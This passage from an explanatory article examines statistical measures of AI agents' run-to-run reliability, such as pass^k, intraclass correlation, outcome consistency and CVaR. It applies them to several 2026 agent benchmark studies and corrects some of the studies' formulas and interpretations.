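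Some of the mixed results may come from the grading. A language model judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six of them received both a pass and a fail. An attempt also fails if it misses a single criterion. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts across all models chose the right venue, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files the decision was based on. An agent can therefore get mixed results on this task even if it recommends the same restaurant every time.

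Koc and colleagues describe run-to-run variation as small because the average success rate for a given model and harness had a median standard deviation of only 2.0 percentage points across the three attempts. But results on individual tasks can change often while the average stays stable, because most of the changes cancel out. Across all the models and harnesses, two attempts at the same task in the same setting disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a within-task variance of 0.11. Each average covers 300 results, so this variance would produce a standard deviation of about √(0.11/300), or 1.9 points, close to the observed median.

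*ShellBench* also contains real pairs of agents with nearly equal averages. In the OpenClaw harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3% of attempts and Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7%, but their pass^3 scores were 32.3% and 24.3%. The gaps are smaller among the leaders, where three combinations of model and harness all averaged 64.7% and had pass^3 scores between 50.0% and 54.7%. With only 100 tasks, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

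### Intraclass correlation

The between-task share of the variance, 63% for Astra, is called the intraclass correlation. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used it to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree. It equals the ordinary correlation between the results of two runs of the same randomly chosen task. For pass-or-fail results, it is (pass^2 − p²)/(p − p²), where p is the average success rate. The mixed agent has a pass^2 of 0.60 and a p of 0.70, so its intraclass correlation is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.21 = 0.52.

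In a study for a workshop at AAAI 2026, Mustahsan and colleagues ran search agents 64 times on each question. They used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, which come in three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The last column of the table follows from the variances they report.

| GAIA questions | Agent | Average success rate | Intraclass correlation | Two runs disagree |
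|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| Level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

The GPT-5 agent has the higher correlation at every level, but its repeated runs give conflicting results less often than the GPT-4o agent's only at Level 1. At Level 2, the two agents' runs conflict about equally often, and the GPT-5 agent's correlation is higher because its total variance is larger, as on the Level 3 questions discussed earlier.

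On FRAMES, the two measures agree. The eight systems' correlations range from 0.496 to 0.735 in the full results, although the abstract gives 0.7118 as the highest. The GPT-5 search agent had the highest average (77.3%) but the lowest correlation, and pairs of its runs disagreed about 18% of the time. The GPT-4o search agent averaged 63.5% and had the highest correlation, and pairs of its runs disagreed about 13% of the time. Runs that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong answers, so part of the inconsistency may come from slow searches.

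Mustahsan and colleagues follow clinical practice in calling a correlation of 0.75 or more good and one below 0.5 poor. These labels don't transfer easily to agents, because the correlation depends on which tasks are in the test. If the shop tested the mixed agent only on the tasks it solves half the time, the correlation would fall from 0.52 to 0, although the agent would be the same.

Mustahsan and colleagues' advice about replacing one agent with another is also debatable. They write on their workshop poster that accuracy improvements are trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation improves too. Suppose the shop replaces the fixed-failure agent with one that solves every request with probability 0.9. The correlation drops from 1 to 0, yet 20 more customers in every hundred get their refunds. How confident the shop can be that such a gain isn't due to chance depends on how precisely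 it has measured the two averages. The correlation is relevant to a separate question, how reliably the new agent repeats a success. Which agent does better at this depends on the number of repeats, because the new agent has the higher pass^3 (0.73 against 0.70) but the lower pass^5 (0.59 against 0.70).

The estimated correlations fell as the number of runs grew. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate was 0.428 after two runs, 0.341 after eight and 0.304 after 64. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on Level 3.

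Much of this drift probably comes from their estimation formula, which uses the variance of the observed success rates as the between-task variance. Observed rates also differ by chance, so the formula overstates the between-task variance by the within-task variance divided by the number of runs. For the random-failure agent, whose true correlation is 0, it would give about 1/3 after two runs and 1/6 after five. A true correlation of 0.30 would come out at about 0.36 after eight runs and 0.31 after 32, close to what Mustahsan and colleagues report for GPT-4o on Level 3. Subtracting the excess keeps the estimate from being systematically too high, though it is still imprecise with only a few runs.

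### The outcome-consistency score

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability independently of accuracy. In the version of their study published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the score for outcome consistency is

average over tasks of (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the observed success rate on task t. A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if exactly half of them succeed. With five runs, a task with four successes or one scores 0.36, and a task with three or two scores 0.04. Another way to write the score for a task is 1 − 4p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ), which is 1 minus the variance of its results as a fraction of the largest possible variance, 0.25.

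An earlier formula contained a mistake. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that documents the same set of measures, divides the sample variance of a task's results by p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ), plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, and subtracts this ratio from 1 to get the score. The ratio was meant to compare the observed variance with the largest variance possible at that success rate. But for pass-or-fail results, the success rate fixes the variance. With K runs, the sample variance equals p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ) multiplied by K/(K − 1). The ratio is therefore the same for every task with mixed results, whether one run in five failed or three. It is slightly above 1, so the score is negative and is raised to the formula's minimum of 0. Tasks whose runs all agree score 1.

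The earlier score was thus the share of tasks with unanimous results. That share is easy to understand, but it falls as the tester adds runs. A task with a success probability of 0.95 produces unanimous results 77% of the time in five runs and 36% of the time in 20.

The new formula distinguishes a task that fails once in five runs from one that fails twice. Like the earlier score, it tends to fall as the tester adds runs, because few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. A task on which the agent has exactly a 50% chance should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. All five agree with probability 1/16, split four to one with probability 5/16, and split three to two with probability 5/8. The expected score is 0.0625 × 1 + 0.3125 × 0.36 + 0.625 × 0.04 = 0.2. With K runs, the formula overstates a task's true score by 4pₜ(1 − pₜ)/K on average. The random-failure agent should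 score 0.16 but would average 0.33 with five runs. Multiplying p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ) by K/(K − 1) before subtracting would correct this. Some tasks would then get negative scores, but the average over tasks would be right.

The score depends on the average success rate, however many runs are used. Its true value is 1 minus four times the within-task variance, and an agent with a high average can't have much variance. For an average success rate p, the lowest possible score is (2p − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A very low average also guarantees a high score, so an agent that solves every task with probability 0.05 scores 0.81. When a newer model has both a higher average and a higher outcome consistency, part of the gain in consistency may follow from the higher average.

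The table gives the true values of the measures for the three imagined agents and for an agent that solves every task with probability 0.9.

| | Fixed-failure agent | Mixed agent | Random-failure agent | Every task at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 0.99999 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
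| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The three agents with a 70% average rank in the same order on pass^5, intraclass correlation and outcome consistency. The fourth agent, however, is slightly more consistent than the mixed agent by outcome consistency but far less consistent by intraclass correlation. Two of its attempts at the same task disagree 18% of the time, compared with 20% for the mixed agent, but its few failures could occur on any task.

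### Consistent results by different routes

Two runs can reach the same correct refund through different steps, which makes an agent's work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure trajectory consistency. One part compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, regardless of order. The other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's actions into another's, and divides by the length of the longer run. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays in one run, and does the same in the next but also asks the customer a question. The runs differ by one action out of four, so their consistency is 0.75. On the Princeton page, both comparisons cover only successful runs, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

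Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls to other services vary across runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation by the mean. The score is e raised to the power of minus the average of these ratios. A refund task that costs an average of 10 cents to run, with a standard deviation of 2 cents, has a ratio of 0.2 and, if cost is the only resource, a score of 0.82.

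Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall consistency score that weights outcomes, trajectories and resource use equally. An agent that always issues the right refund can still lose much of that score if it takes different steps each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varying the steps isn't always a fault, and suggest leaving trajectories out of the score for open-ended creative work.

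## How inconsistent tested agents are

In one test of programming assistants, the average score stayed steady while scores on individual tasks varied. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) describes the benchmark, which the company Explyt uses in nightly checks of its own assistant. It has 16 scenarios, drawn from interviews with programmers and anonymised records of product use. A second language model plays the programmer in each scenario, once as a relaxed user and once as an irritable one, which makes 32 tasks. Each episode receives six scores. One records whether the work passes formal checks, such as the project's own tests. A language model that reads the whole episode gives the other five. The overall quality index is the plain average of the six, from 0 to 100.

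Podivilov and colleagues ran one agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, through all 32 tasks five times. They chose a mid-range model because it would be strong enough to finish many scenarios but inconsistent enough to show some variance. The index averaged 67.28 with a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, but half of the tasks passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others.

| Runs passed, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
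|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The agent passed 116 of its 160 episodes, or 72.5%. An agent with that success probability on every task would pass all five runs on about 6 of the 32 tasks. An agent with the same overall success rate whose result on each task never changed would do so on about 23. This agent did so on 15. Its within-task variance is about 0.13 out of a total of 0.20, so it is somewhat closer to the random-failure agent than to the fixed-failure agent. Any two of its runs disagree on about 8 of the 32 tasks.

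The index hardly moves because most of these changes cancel out. If eight tasks change outcome between two runs, usually about four go from fail to pass and four from pass to fail, though the balance is seldom exact. If the tasks are independent, the number of passes has a variance of 32 × 0.128 = 4.1, or a standard deviation of about two tasks. Each task is worth 3.1 points on the formal score, but that score makes up only a sixth of the index, so two tasks move the index by about one point, close to the 0.94 points observed.

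Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the index's variance to the formal checks. They conclude that a compact test is stable enough for their purposes, which is fair for the index. They also write that the variance comes from a small set of unstable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with 16 of the 32 tasks being unstable. Some of those 16 may be close calls, since an episode fails if it misses a single check and the simulated programmer's wording varies between runs. The 0.94 figure also covers only reruns of one set-up. When an outside provider rather than Explyt hosted the model, the index was 60.6, almost seven points lower, although more episodes passed the formal checks.

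Gains and losses between passes also largely cancel in *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery with 80 problems. An agent built on a DeepSeek model solved 18, 18 and 16 problems in three passes, and one built on a Gemini model solved 17, 16 and 15. The intraclass correlations were 0.66 and 0.69. With average success rates of about 22% and 20%, these correlations imply that two passes by the same agent had different outcomes on eight or nine problems, even though their totals differed by at most two.

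### Repeating professional tasks

Sediqin and colleagues tested five models on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments such as pricing options or interpreting clinical data. Each model attempted each task five times. The benchmark gives partial credit, so they sorted every score into one of three bands (pass, partial or fail) and counted a task as varied if its five runs fell into more than one band. Between 18% and 46% of the tasks varied, depending on the model. They later added three newer models, and also analysed public leaderboard runs on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, where a run can only pass or fail.

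| Share of tasks that varied over five runs | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 36% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | 40% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 42% |

On Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues compared the repeats with an earlier recorded run of each task. For each of the five original models, the average over all 50 tasks changed by 0.03 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores changed more on tasks whose repeats varied. They fell by between 0.12 and 0.31 on average where the recorded run was a pass, and rose by between 0.27 and 0.67 where it was a failure.

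This pattern doesn't show that the agents got worse at some tasks and better at others. As Sediqin and colleagues point out, the score on a task that an agent has already passed can only stay the same or fall. The random-failure agent would show the same pattern with no change in its ability. It would pass 70% of the time on later runs, so its average score would fall by 0.3 on tasks it first passed and rise by 0.7 on tasks it first failed. Because 70% of tasks are in the first group and 30% are in the second, the two changes cancel (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7).

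The rates in the table are rough. For GPT-5.6 Sol's 18%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 31%. Sonnet 4.6 was also run five times in a separate campaign on 87 tasks, from which the 50 were drawn. Its results varied on only 25% of the 87, so a random draw of 50 should have contained about 13 varied tasks, but in the second campaign, on the 50, its results varied on 23. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures and accept that five runs give only a sample of an agent's stability. Chance alone would seldom produce such a large gap. The agent's environment may have changed between the campaigns, as it does for the clustered-failure agent when its database is slow.

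A model's stability on one benchmark also doesn't carry over to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol varied least on Agents' Last Exam but tied for the most variation on Terminal-Bench. Opus 5.5 was less stable than Opus 5 on one benchmark and more stable on the other. The comparison is imperfect because the Terminal-Bench runs came from leaderboard submissions, and Sediqin and colleagues did not control their harnesses or settings. Still, a buyer who chose the most stable agent on one benchmark could easily be wrong about its stability on the other kind of work.

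### A search system in use

Benchmarks may contain an unusual number of borderline tasks, so results from a deployed system are a useful check. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a system at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. The agent decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once, and when to stop. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times and checked whether it retrieved the page known to contain the answer.

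In a single run, the agent found the right page 61.5% of the time. Over ten runs, it found the page every time for 50.9% of the questions, only sometimes for 18.5%, and never for 30.6%. An agent with a 61.5% chance of success on every question would have found the page in all ten runs for less than 1% of questions.

These three percentages also limit how the variance can split. On the mixed questions, the agent found the page in about 57% of runs on average. However much that rate varies from question to question, the within-task variance is at most about 0.05 of a total of 0.24, so at least 79% of the variance lies between questions. By this measure, the Adobe system is much closer to the fixed-failure agent than Explyt's GLM-5.1 agent is. Two runs of the Adobe system disagree on at most one question in ten.

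An agent can answer correctly using a different page, or find the right page and still answer wrongly, so Gupta and colleagues also had a language model compare the answers in pairs. It judged that 8,092 pairs, about 24% of the total, differed in meaning. The researchers caution that the study covers one system and one kind of question, so the percentages may not hold for others.

### Fifteen models over two years

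Rabanser and colleagues asked whether newer models are more consistent. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of GAIA's 165 validation tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so most of the variation had to come from sources other than random sampling.

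Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, a score that also covers robustness and predictability, improved only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to take the same types of action each time they ran a task but in a different order, and the computation they used varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

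Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more because it has more ways to solve a problem. *Key Findings*, the Princeton group's web summary of the study, concludes that scaling alone won't make agents reliable and that developers need to work on reliability directly.

A small model's outcomes can look consistent because it nearly always fails, since the consistency score is lowest at a success rate of one half. The study doesn't rule out this simpler explanation. The same arithmetic could explain why, for most models, consistency on GAIA rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder. Rabanser and colleagues had expected it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. If harder tasks take a strong model's success rate from 0.9 to 0.6, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0.04. If they take a weak model's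 success rate from 0.4 to 0.1, its score rises from 0.04 to 0.64. Comparing models of similar accuracy would separate the two explanations. This arithmetic doesn't apply to the order of actions, so inconsistency there is better evidence that the agents work differently from run to run.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they used a single harness for each, so another harness might give different results. The choice of measures and the way they are combined are partly subjective. Running agents at temperature zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures where some are most accurate.

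### Randomness, unclear requests and changing plans

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) identifies three sources of inconsistency in agents that operate a computer: randomness during execution, ambiguity in the instructions, and changes in the agent's plan from one run to the next. Each source needs a different remedy.

Suppose a customer at the refund desk writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks the shop to "sort it out". The agent pays a refund in 70% of episodes and sends a replacement in the rest, but the test accepts only a refund. On this task, the agent looks like the random-failure agent. Lowering the temperature might make it read the request the same way every time, but it could then always send a replacement. A clearer request, or an agent that asks the customer what she wants, would remove the problem. Wording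 can matter even when the meaning is clear. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents five paraphrases of each instruction and found that sensitivity to wording differed greatly between models, although most models coped well with simulated tool faults.

The Adobe study has the most detailed evidence on plans. For each pair of runs with different answers, Gupta and colleagues looked for the first step where the agent's actions differed.

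| First difference between the two runs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| Wording of the final answer only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tool or document collection | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference was the number of searches the agent ran at once in its first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. For example, when asked about usage reporting in one product, the agent began with four searches in one run and three in another. Gupta and colleagues propose using fixed rules for such decisions but have not tested whether this helps. The first difference between two runs may not be why their answers differ, and the shares depend on how different two searches must be to count as different. Fixed rules for searching also wouldn't remove every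 conflict, because in 185 pairs the agent followed the same steps and still made directly contradictory factual claims.

An agent's choice of approach can determine whether it completes a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to run the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result from it. When the code broke, agents either repaired the fault or abandoned the original code and wrote their own. On the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. At these rates, an agent that chose between them by a coin toss would succeed about 82% of the time, while one that always repaired would succeed 96% of the time and vary less. The real gain would probably be smaller, because agents may turn to rewriting when a repair is unusually difficult.

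Faults in the harness and updates to it can also cause inconsistency. During a weekly check of Explyt's own assistant, Podivilov and colleagues found crashes caused by a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations finish in a certain order. The race condition was barely noticeable in the final answers. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate in one version of the harness Codex CLI than in another, where it ran fewer commands and wrote much less.

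Nadgir and colleagues also report a real pair of agents with the same average. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two harnesses, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that the harness changes which tasks a model can solve. The kinds of failure support this interpretation, since OpenCode mostly ran out of time or couldn't install software, while CORE-Agent more often computed the wrong quantity. However, each harness attempted each task only once, and two runs of a single agent with an 82.1% chance of solving each task would also be expected to differ on 11 or 12 tasks. Some of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, and measuring how much would require repeated runs in both harnesses.

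### What training can change

Developers often improve agents by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a trained model attempts tasks many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. In the Thinkingbox comparison, this training raised single-attempt success but hardly changed pass@20, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The model probably became more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without learning to solve many new ones.

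Suppose a refund agent starts with a 30% chance of succeeding at each of seven tasks out of ten and no chance at the other three. Training raises the 30% to 90%, but the agent still has no chance at the other three.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Pass@20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pass^5 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| Within-task variance | 0.15 | 0.06 |
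| Intraclass correlation | 0.11 | 0.73 |

The average triples while pass@20 stays at 0.70, because a 30% chance of success per attempt already gives a more than 99.9% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The agent has moved most of the way towards the fixed-failure agent. This is a large improvement for a shop whose customers ask once. A programmer who can generate 20 solutions and test them automatically gains mainly by needing fewer attempts.

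A steady pass@20 is weak evidence that training did no harm, because it would barely change if a task's success rate fell from 90% to 30%. Each task's single-attempt success rate would show such a loss.

### Longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (March 2026) examines how reliability changes with task length and claims that growing variance is a sign of capable models. Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of pass-or-fail results. Their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises from 0.02 at 98% to a peak of 0.25 at 50%. A model whose success rate drops from near 100% towards 50% on longer tasks must therefore show more variance. A weaker model that starts near 50% and falls towards zero will show less.

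A simple calculation produces both patterns. Suppose two agents must each get every step of a task right. One has a 99% chance of success at each step and the other has a 90% chance, independently of the other steps.

| Steps in the task | Success rate, 99% per step | Variance | Success rate, 90% per step | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
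| 30 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The better agent's variance rises throughout the table, while the weaker agent's rises and then falls sharply. Both agents fail at random and differ only in how soon their failures add up; the better agent doesn't take more risks or switch between more strategies. Its variance also begins to fall after about 69 steps, when its success rate drops below one half. Growing variance goes with capability here, but it adds no information beyond the average success rates.

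A stronger claim would be that, as tasks get longer, results on the same task become less repeatable than the average success rate alone requires. Dividing the within-task variance by p(1 − p) tests this, because the ratio is the share of variance within tasks, or 1 minus the intraclass correlation. The GAIA results of Mustahsan and colleagues offer a small example, using difficulty in place of length. Their GPT-5 agent succeeded 62.3% of the time on the easiest questions and 44.2% on the hardest, so p(1 − p) barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.247. The share of variance within questions rose from 23% to 37%, which the change in p(1 − p) can't explain, so the agent's results were less repeatable on harder questions. But there are only 26 questions at the hardest level, and the GPT-4o agent's within-question share fell and then rose across the three levels.

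METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, also relates success to task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate across tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80%.

An agent's 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five on average, though its success rate on any one task of that length may be different. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. It might solve the same four out of every five one-hour tasks every time and never solve the fifth, like the fixed-failure agent, or it might solve every one-hour task with probability 0.8. Both patterns would produce the same curve and the same two horizons.

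The gap between the two horizons doesn't show how consistent an agent is from run to run either. In this example, the success rate falls from 80% to 50% as tasks become eight times longer. Such a gradual decline means that task length predicts success only weakly. The rest of the variation may come from lasting differences between tasks, such as the software involved, or from chance from run to run. Only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two.

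### When the average is close to 100%

Inconsistency in outcomes has to shrink as average success approaches 100%. CORE-Bench is useful for measuring what remains, because the best agents solve almost all of its tasks. Nadgir and colleagues ran five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each in Codex CLI. The average pass rate was 93%, and the more accurate agents were also more consistent.

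They stress that the sample is small, and part of this result is arithmetic. In earlier single runs, the five agents scored between 84.6% and 97.4%. However randomly an agent fails, its outcome consistency can't be below 0.48 at the lower score or below 0.90 at the higher one. But the more accurate agents also used more similar amounts of text from run to run, which isn't a mathematical consequence of higher accuracy. So they may also have been steadier in how they worked.

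The remaining failures were hard to anticipate. After each run, Nadgir and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was. The average answer was 32%, far below the actual pass rate, and none of the agents appeared to do better than guessing at telling their correct results from their wrong ones. Agents reported lower confidence when more commands had failed during the run, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final result was right. If an agent passes 93% of the time but can't identify which runs failed, its user still has to check every result or accept the errors.

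A high average success rate is also less useful when many tasks must all succeed. If the shop's agent compiles the same 50 reports every night and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, all 50 will be correct on about 61% of nights. An agent that always failed on the same 1% of reports would either get all 50 right every night or get the same ones wrong every night, and the shop could take those off its list.

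On harder work, average success is still well below the level at which there is little room for outcomes to vary between runs, and a higher average doesn't reliably mean that fewer tasks change outcome. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Sediqin and colleagues examined, Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the 66 recorded runs and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 19, yet 42% of tasks changed outcome for each.

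## Graded scores and worst cases

When the refund shop scores each episode by the share of the owed money the customer receives, agents with equal averages can have different variances, as the fee-deducting and all-or-nothing agents did. Even two agents with the same average and variance can give their worst-served customers very different shares of what they are owed.

Suppose Agent X pays either 60% or 100% of the refund, with equal chance. Agent Y pays 85%, except in one episode in 17, when the payment never goes out. X averages 0.8 and is always 0.2 away from that average, so its variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Y also averages 16/17 × 0.85 = 0.8. Its usual score is 0.05 above the average and its rare zero is 0.8 below, so its variance is 16/17 × 0.05² + 1/17 × 0.8² = 0.04. Because variance squares each distance, Y's one large deviation in 17 episodes adds about as much as X's moderate deviation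 in every episode.

### Measuring the bad episodes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average score in the worst given fraction of episodes. It comes from finance, where the worst outcomes are the largest losses. To estimate CVaR at 20%, a tester sorts the scores and averages the lowest fifth, which is 17 scores out of 85. Agent Y is expected to score zero in five of those 17 episodes and 0.85 in the other twelve, so its CVaR is 12 × 0.85/17 = 0.6. Agent X's lowest 17 scores are all 0.6, so its CVaR is also 0.6. The two agents therefore have the same average, variance and CVaR at 20%, but their CVaRs differ at almost any other fraction.

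| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of the worst 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average of all episodes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Episodes scoring at least 0.5 | 100% | 94% |
| Episodes scoring at least 0.8 | 50% | 94% |
| Episodes scoring at least 0.9 | 50% | 0% |

Agent X is better over the worst 10% and agent Y is better over the worst half, so a tester who picks the fraction after seeing the results can make either agent look safer.

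The last three rows give the share of episodes that reach a threshold. This measure is easy to explain and suits work with a real cut-off, such as a legal minimum refund, but it counts a near miss the same as a complete failure. At a threshold of 0.8, Y looks much better than X, although Y's failures leave the customer with nothing and X's leave her with 60%.

The simplest measure is the lowest episode score in the test. It shows a disaster that an average would hide, but not how often disasters happen. An agent that scores zero once in 17 episodes has the same worst case as one that scores zero half the time.

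For pass-or-fail results, CVaR provides no information beyond the average. The fixed-failure and random-failure agents both fail in 30% of episodes, so the worst 20% are all failures and the CVaR is 0 for both.

None of these measures separates variation within tasks from variation between tasks if the tester pools all the episodes. An agent that always scores 0.6 on half of the shop's tasks and 1.0 on the other half has the same pooled scores as Agent X. Calculating the CVaR for each task and then averaging would distinguish them, giving 0.8 for this agent and 0.6 for X.

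### The lowest score in a few runs

The worst observed score can only stay the same or fall as a tester adds runs. The chance of seeing at least one zero from Agent Y is about 17% with three runs, 26% with five, 45% with ten and 95% with 50. After five runs, the tester has most likely seen 0.85 every time. In that case, Y appears to have a higher average than it really does, no variation and a worst case of 0.85. Five runs of X almost always include a 0.6, so X usually looks worse on all three measures.

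A similar rule holds for any agent whose runs are independent and whose scores don't tie. Each of n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the lowest, so the next run has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring lower than all n before it, which is 1 in 6 after 5 runs and 1 in 51 after 50. Comparing agents' worst cases is fair only if the agents had the same number of runs.

CVaR depends less on the number of runs, but a useful estimate needs more than one run in the worst fraction. With five runs, the worst 20% is a single run, so the CVaR is just the lowest score. For the worst 5% to include two runs, a tester needs 40 runs.

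### Worst cases in a data-collection test

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, report all of these measures for eight models on ComtradeBench, a test with invented trade records. An agent has to download every page of a table from a simulated data service, remove duplicates and summary rows, retry when the service briefly fails, and submit the cleaned records. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted. Each model attempted each of five tasks ten times, and the data and faults changed with the random seed.

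| | Average | Lowest score | CVaR at 20% | Episodes at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0 | 0.720 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 60% |

Haiku and GPT-5 have nearly equal average scores. Haiku, the smaller model, does better on the lowest score and on CVaR, while GPT-5 reaches 0.9 more often. Much of the difference comes from a task that mixes several kinds of fault. Haiku scored about 0.82 every time because it missed some of the records. GPT-5 had six perfect episodes, three at 0.81 and one at zero.

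That single zero accounts for the whole difference in CVaR. The worst 20% of 50 episodes is ten episodes, so a CVaR of 0.720 means GPT-5's ten lowest scores add up to 7.2. One of them is zero, so the other nine average 0.80. If GPT-5 had scored 0.81 in the failed episode, its CVaR would have been about 0.80, the same as Haiku's. An agent that collapses in 2% of episodes has about a 36% chance of completing 50 without a collapse, so a repeat of the test could easily have found no difference. GPT-5 may also have been more variable because it ran at its provider's default temperature. Haiku ran at temperature zero, which GPT-5 doesn't accept.

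Zhang and colleagues also calculate a "reliability gap", the average minus the worst score at the hardest level. GPT-5 had the largest gap of the eight models, 0.930, even though it ranked third by average, so the gap does reveal a failure that the average conceals. Ranking agents by the gap can give odd results, though, because an agent that scores zero at the hardest level has a gap equal to its average, and a better average then makes the gap larger. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B scored zero in every episode and therefore have a gap of zero, the best possible value. The gap is informative only alongside the average and the worst score.

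A low score is more useful when the tester can find out what caused it. GPT-4o averaged 0.805 overall, but on the task with duplicate records it scored 0 in six episodes and 1 in the other four. Zhang and colleagues extended this to 30 episodes, and GPT-4o solved 14, so its average was 0.47 even though every episode scored either 0 or 1. It began every episode by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1. In the 14 successful episodes it eventually tried page 1, but in the 16 failures it repeated the rejected request four to nine times and then submitted an empty table. The error message was partly responsible, because it carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault.

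Worst-case scores also depend on whether the scorer gives bad work a low score. ComtradeBench's original scorer checked the form of the submission and the agent's description of its work, but never compared the data with the correct answer. An empty table with the right format and a good description scored 0.648, so an agent that returned no data would seem to have done a mediocre job. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

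A sixth task shows the problem with pooling. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because the 750 records it required didn't fit within the models' output limits, and every model that attempted it scored close to zero. If they had kept it, its ten episodes would have made up most of the worst 20%, and Haiku's CVaR would have fallen from 0.80 to about 0.15, even though Haiku's behaviour on the other tasks would have been the same.

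### Money as the score

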